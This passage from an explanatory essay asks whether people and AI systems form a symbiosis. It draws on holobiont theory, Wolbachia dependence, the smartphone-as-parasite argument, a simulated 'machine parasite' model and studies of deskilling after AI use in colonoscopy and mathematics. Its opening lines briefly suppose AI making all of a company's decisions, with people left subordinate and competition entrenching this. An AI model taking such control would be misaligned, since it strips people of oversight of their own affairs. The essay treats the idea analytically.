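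The warning about control doesn't depend on a transition either. If a company let AI make all its decisions, its employees would be subordinate even if the company never reproduced. According to evolutionary theory, competition might entrench this arrangement once such companies could reproduce.

### Symbiogenesis as a hopeful model

Other researchers find the idea of a merger more encouraging. In September 2026, the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, held a two-day working group on symbiogenesis and machine intelligence. Its organisers were Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google, James Evans of the University of Chicago and Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) explains that they wanted an alternative to thinking of AI as either a master or a subservient tool.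 Evans says that AI "in some sense becomes part of us", and hopes that this view can guide technology towards human prosperity and safety.

The group plans a position paper and is seeking money to study combined human and machine systems, which it calls "centaurs". Evans considers the approach promising, but so far the group has presented an agenda rather than evidence of a merger. Google, which sells AI, paid for part of the meeting, so the arguments should be checked carefully, though Google's interest does not make them wrong.

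In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Evans and colleagues had already studied how copying can begin among computer programs. They started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated them again. During a run, either program could overwrite itself or the other. The researchers did not reward copying, but in about 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves emerged and spread within 16,000 rounds. This could happen even without random mutations. In another, very simple programming language, self-copying programs were possible but never appeared on their own.

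Agüera y Arcas regards the emergence of these programs as a form of symbiogenesis, because small pieces of code that do a little copying combine into programs that do more. The experiments show that replication can begin without anyone intending it, if programs can overwrite one another. This is relevant to the route in which AI systems form their own lineages. But the experiments included no people, and nothing in them tied a program's reproduction to that of a different kind of partner. Chatbots also don't normally spread by overwriting one another at random, since companies decide when to copy or replace them.

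### Does the holobiont fit better?

A holobiont is a host together with its microbes. It may seem a more realistic comparison because its members can keep separate bodies and genomes. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg proposed that selection acts on this combination as a whole. Moran and Sloan (2015) agree in *The Hologenome Concept* that it sometimes does. For example, aphids rely on the bacterium *Buchnera* for nutrients, and mothers pass it directly to their young. Each partner has features that make sense only as adaptations for the success of both.

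Most microbes have no such tie to their hosts, because they spread horizontally. A characteristic set of microbes does not prove a shared history either. Moran and Sloan point out that showerheads also have characteristic microbial communities, because only some of the microbes in water can live there. Even a host's dependence on its microbes is weak evidence of a shared history. The vertebrate gut needs microbes to develop normally, but this may mean only that animals adapted to something that was always present.

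A chatbot that a company supplies to millions of people resembles these acquired microbes much more than *Buchnera*. Children get it from the company, in the same version their neighbours get, and it keeps running if their family dies out. People who cannot work without it may simply have adapted to a service that was always available.

Theis, Dheilly and colleagues (2016), in *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right*, reply that critics have made the theory stricter than it is. Their definition covers all of a host's microbes, however the host acquired them. In their view, the holobiont can be one unit of selection among several and need not be the main one. The two sides quote the original claim differently, with "the unit" in Moran and Sloan's paper and "a unit" in the reply. By analogy with this looser definition, a person and a chatbot could already count as a unit, but that would not establish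 whether selection acts on them together.

*Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* describes a theoretical model by Roughgarden in which selection can act on holobionts without strict inheritance, even when microbes move between hosts, as long as the holobionts differ in ways that affect their survival or reproduction. A company that trains its next chatbot on its users' conversations also carries something from one generation to the next. But everyone receives the new chatbot, including people who contributed nothing, so the most successful users gain no special advantage for their children.

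### Four meanings of "unit of selection"

Some of the dispute arises because "unit of selection" has several meanings. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd distinguishes four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains. For example, when faster deer escape predators and leave more young, each deer is an "interactor" and the genes it passes on are "replicators". The table applies all four meanings to a person and a mass-market chatbot.

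| Meaning | What it requires | A person and a shared chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Interactor | Its traits as a whole affect how many copies of its replicators survive | Possible, if differences in how people used the chatbot affected how many children they had |
| Replicator or reproducer | It passes its structure on to copies or offspring | No, because people have children and the company copies the chatbot separately |
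| Beneficiary | It gains from selection, in the long run or by acquiring adaptations | No, because the pair has no descendants through which to gain |
| Manifestor of adaptation | It has adaptations that belong to the whole | Doubtful, because the company designs the chatbot to suit its users |

An interactor need not have adaptations as a whole, though the encyclopedia says people commonly assume that it does. The last meaning is the most open to argument. According to *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning*, partners that reproduce separately can still qualify if they have evolved close interdependence, communication and physical integration, as plants and their root fungi may have. A chatbot can communicate with its user and adjust to them, but so far this fit comes from engineering and learning, not from selection among user-chatbot pairs.

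Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg quote Lloyd as saying that the holobiont qualifies in all four senses. Douglas and Inkpen accept the distinctions but argue that none of them determines where the holobiont's boundary lies. A flower can affect a bee's survival more than a harmless microbe in the bee's gut does, yet the holobiont includes the microbe and leaves out the flower. Biologists who want to know what affects the bee have no general reason to stop at its microbes. Douglas and Inkpen recommend naming the specific organisms and interactions instead.

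Drawing a boundary around only a person and a chatbot is just as hard to justify. The chatbot's answers depend on the company that trains it, the people who wrote its training material and the data centre that runs it. Someone studying how a student writes with a chatbot might reasonably consider only the two of them, but would also need to include the company to explain a sudden change in the chatbot's behaviour.

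A person and an AI system might also think as one without becoming a single evolutionary individual. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) describes five levels of integration, starting with tools that people can give up without changing how they think. At the highest level, a person and an AI system would keep a shared record of events, which both could revise and use for many kinds of thinking, in line with the person's goals and values. Someone who cannot find their way without a navigation app may still be far from that level. Shi judges that no current system has reached it.

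## How can a helpful partner be told from a parasite?

Someone who cannot find their way without a navigation app depends on it, but this dependence doesn't show whether the app has made them better off. Biologists face the same problem with hosts that cannot live without their microbes. Removing the microbes shows what the host needs now, but not whether the microbes have benefited it, because a host can come to need a partner that never helped it.

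### Dependence without benefit

In experiments published in 1978, bacteria infected a population of free-living amoebas and killed most of them. A few amoebas survived with the bacteria inside their cells, and before long they could not live without them. Sullivan (2017) explains in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* that the infection had suppressed the amoebas' production of an enzyme, which the bacteria then had to supply. Biologists call this "addictive symbiosis", in which one partner creates a new need in the other. Sullivan, a cell biologist, doubts that the bacteria ever improved the amoebas' fitness.

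A similar dependence occurs in nature in *Asobara tabida*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae. Its cells contain *Wolbachia*, bacteria that mothers pass to their young. In *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001) found the bacteria in every wasp they tested from 13 populations. When they removed the bacteria with antibiotics, the females produced no mature eggs. The treated wasps were normal in size and activity, and the males were still fertile. The antibiotic itself probably did not cause the loss of eggs, because a closely related wasp that carries no *Wolbachia* still made eggs after treatment.

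*A. tabida* carries three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004) gave larvae doses of antibiotic too weak to clear the whole infection and bred wasps with different combinations of strains. They found that the wasps depend on one of the strains to produce eggs. Females with only that strain had about 255 eggs each, but none after a full dose of antibiotic. The dependence is slightly weaker in some places. According to *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, cured females from a Canadian strain of wasps make a few eggs, which then abort.

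The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs before the bacterium arrived, so the bacterium should not be credited with all 255 eggs. Dedeine and colleagues consider several explanations for the wasp's dependence. The bacterium may have duplicated the work of a wasp gene, which mutations could then disable without harm. It may have disrupted egg production until the wasp's genes adapted to it, so that they now fail when it is missing. Or it may produce a poison that sterilises daughters, along with an antidote that only infected daughters have. The researchers also do not rule out that the bacterium increased egg production at first, in which case it began as a mutualist.

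The other two strains show how a microbe can spread without making any wasp more fertile. When a male carrying one of them mates with a female that does not, about 78 per cent of the daughters die. Infected females avoid this loss, so they leave more daughters than uninfected females, but no more than if the infection had never existed. Anyone who compared the two groups of females would wrongly conclude that the bacterium was good for wasps.

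Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled what happens after two species become unable to live apart. Natural selection favours symbionts that multiply fastest inside a host, but it also favours hosts whose symbionts benefit them. In many simulations each species evolved to exploit the other, and the host ended up no better off than before they began to coevolve. Symbionts were more likely to exploit their hosts when they could move between them. The researchers assumed that whatever helps one partner harms the other, so the model shows that mutual exploitation can evolve but not how common it is.

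### Two baselines

The two-species equations show why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose that a host species could once sustain 100 individuals alone, but after a long partnership can sustain only 20. The partner can still sustain 100 alone, and both effects are still 0.5:

N1 = 20 + 0.5·N2

N2 = 100 + 0.5·N1

The host population settles at about 93 and the partner's at about 147. Without the partner, the host population would now fall to 20, so it depends on the partner for 73 of its 93. But it was 100 before the two species met, so the partnership has reduced it by about 7 overall. A biologist who saw only the present would still call this a mutualism, because each species adds to the other's numbers.

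The host can lose some independence without ending up worse off. If its own capacity had fallen only to 40, it would be at 120 with the partner, and it would break even at a capacity of 25.

Relationships can also improve. *Wolbachia* in Californian fruit flies once caused females to lay fewer eggs. Less than 20 years later, infected females laid more eggs in the laboratory than uninfected ones, according to *From Parasite to Mutualist*. Biologists could detect the change because they still had uninfected flies for comparison.

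### Smartphones and the question of who gains

Rachael Brown, a philosopher of science at the Australian National University (ANU), and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, argue in *Your smartphone is a parasite, according to evolution* (2025) that people's relationship with smartphones began benignly and became parasitic, as mutualisms in nature sometimes do. They say phones now take people's time, attention and personal information for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers. ANU's *Smartphones* quotes the argument in a more limited form, as applying "at least some of the time".

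Brown explains that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users struggle with both, because the exploitation is often hidden and they already rely on their phones for tasks such as remembering and navigating. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice is not enough, and they want legal limits on addictive features and on the sale of personal data. The comparison with fig trees supports part of their case, because a tree can drop an unpollinated fig and keep the rest, but it is harder for a phone user to give up the distractions without also losing maps and calls.

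One objection is that biologists measure parasitism by its effect on survival and reproduction, and an evening spent on a phone need not affect either. Brown and Brooks could rightly reply that people care about more than leaving descendants, but then the benefits of a phone count as well, and an hour someone willingly spends talking to a friend should not be counted as a loss.

It is also unclear whether life without a phone should mean giving one up today or never having had one in 1990. Giving one up today is harder, because other people and businesses now expect everyone to have one. Sullivan describes a similar change with bottled water. As it became popular, the 2015 edition of a plumbing code halved the number of drinking fountains it required, and a university in Florida built a football stadium with none. A spectator there may badly need bottled water yet be no better off than when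 stadiums had fountains. The change is in people's surroundings rather than their abilities, and it affects even those who never bought a bottle.

For now, calling a chatbot a parasite is mostly a claim about the company behind it. Unlike a tapeworm, which gains from its host's food, a phone gains nothing from its owner's attention. In a summary of Brown and Brooks's academic paper, Downes (2025) notes that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it and its apps. The same is true of a chatbot, whose users provide money and data to a company. Popularity might keep a particular AI model in service for longer, but the company can still retire it when a better one is ready. The company's profits don't prove that it is a parasite, since a business can make money from customers who are glad to pay.

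### A simulated machine parasite

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) looked for signs of parasitism in the flow of information between a person and a machine. They describe a vicious circle in which asking a chatbot takes less effort than finding things out directly, so the user asks more often and becomes worse at working without it. Meanwhile, the machine learns about the user and, through the user, about surroundings it cannot observe itself.

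They modelled this as a stochastic game, in which the players' choices and chance together determine what happens next. The players are a user, a machine and the user's environment, and each has two possible states. The user either knows the task well (*s* = 1) or does not (*s* = 0). The machine runs on a strong or weak AI model (*m*), and the environment is complex or simple (*e*). In each round the user sends a prompt (*r*) and the machine gives a reply (*o*). The probability that the user will know the task well in the next round is

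P = σ[w₀ + wₛs + o(wᵣr + wₘm) + wₑe + g·s·o]

where the *w*s and *g* are weights that the researchers choose. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. Similar equations govern the machine, which responds to prompts, and the environment, which responds to the user.

The simulated user does not know these equations and learns by trial and error which prompts work. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward for each action in each state and revises that estimate after every round. Because chance affects the outcome, Hu-Bolz and Stovold ran each simulation 50 times and averaged the results.

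They then measured how far the user and machine had become linked. Entropy is the uncertainty about a state. It is one bit if two states are equally likely and zero if the state never changes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one player's state reveals about the other's:

I(S;M) = Σ p(s,m) log₂[p(s,m) / (p(s)p(m))]

The sum covers every combination of states, and *p* is how often each occurs. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who is influencing whom. Transfer entropy can help because it measures how much one player's past improves a prediction of the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past reveals. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the user's state at each step, and the machine always copies the user's previous state. Their current states are unrelated, so their mutual information is zero, but transfer entropy is one bit from user to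 machine and zero from machine to user.

In the "machine parasite" case, the researchers set wₘ to 0.1, so that the machine barely influenced the user, and made the machine's next state depend heavily on its current one, with a weight of 5. The user's entropy stayed high while the machine's fell. Mutual information rose early and then dropped. Measured by transfer entropy, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as the machine extracting information from the user to reduce its own uncertainty, and they call the behaviour parasitic.

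The settings may explain part of the result. A weight of 5, taken alone, gives a strong machine a 99.3 per cent chance of staying strong, so its entropy could fall without much help from the user. More importantly, this case leaves out the harm that the researchers set out to study, because a machine with almost no influence on the user can hardly make the user less capable. If the machine gains and the user loses nothing, the relationship is commensalism rather than parasitism.

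One-way flow could still harm the user in ways the model does not include. For example, a translator whose corrections train a replacement system may later lose work. To show parasitism, a simulation would have to include such losses and compare the user with an identical one who never had the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold plan to calibrate their model with real data from user studies, but until they do, it cannot establish whether ChatGPT is a parasite.

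### When people lose access to AI

Studies of real users can measure the cost that is missing from the simulation. One of them comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before its arrival with the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their results followed the same pattern as the host in the equations:

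| Situation | Host numbers in the equations | Colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the partner arrived | 100 | 28.4% |
| With the partner | 93 | 25.3% |
| Without the partner, after dependence or exposure | 20 | 22.4% |

A hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would credit the tool with a gain of about three percentage points. But doctors using the tool found adenomas less often than they had before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. The six-point fall in their detection rate without AI is stronger evidence, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of these tools may have the same problem. If doctors in a trial use AI on some patients and then perform worse on the others, the tool will seem more useful than it is.

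The study was observational, so AI may not be the cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warns against blaming AI alone. If the tool did reduce the doctors' skill, it mainly harmed patients with undetected growths, so patients could also be the "host".

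*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues that found no such loss. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years, analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies and, like the Polish study, used performance before AI as the baseline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before AI improved even when they worked without it, while those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. The longer follow-up is an advantage over the Polish study, but the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the Polish study, where all the doctors were experienced. The Polish centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, although unusually high rates tend to drop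 back anyway.

Randomised experiments offer a clearer test of cause and effect. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one carried out in 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions across about 50 classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and others had no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without the chatbot, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did as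 well on the test as those who had practised with no AI.

The 17 per cent figure compares students who used the chatbot with students who had no AI in those lessons, so it may reflect learning the chatbot users missed rather than skill they lost. The chatbot users also did better than the other students while they had access to it. If they could always use one, they might depend on it and still benefit, unlike the Polish doctors. But schools usually want students to be able to do some mathematics themselves.

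Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after only about ten minutes. In their first experiment, people solved fraction problems alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and skipped more. However, the comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

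A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot was available. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. Scores fell by 11 percentage points from the first test among people who mainly asked the chatbot for answers, and rose by 5 among those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference may partly reflect the kind of people in each group. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, which made it easy to stop trying. Ten minutes is also too short to show that a long-standing skill has decayed.

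AI can also leave people more capable afterwards. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who studied mathematics with help written by ChatGPT made learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who had no help. The help was teaching material prepared in advance, so learners could not ask the chatbot to do the next problem for them.

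Researchers will find it harder to compare AI users with people who have never used AI. The control group in the 2026 experiments worked without AI for about a quarter of an hour, but many of its members had probably used chatbots before. If almost everyone uses chatbots, researchers will be like biologists who study *A. tabida* and cannot find an uninfected population. Budzyń and colleagues could compare the Polish doctors' work before and after the AI arrived only because the centres had earlier records.
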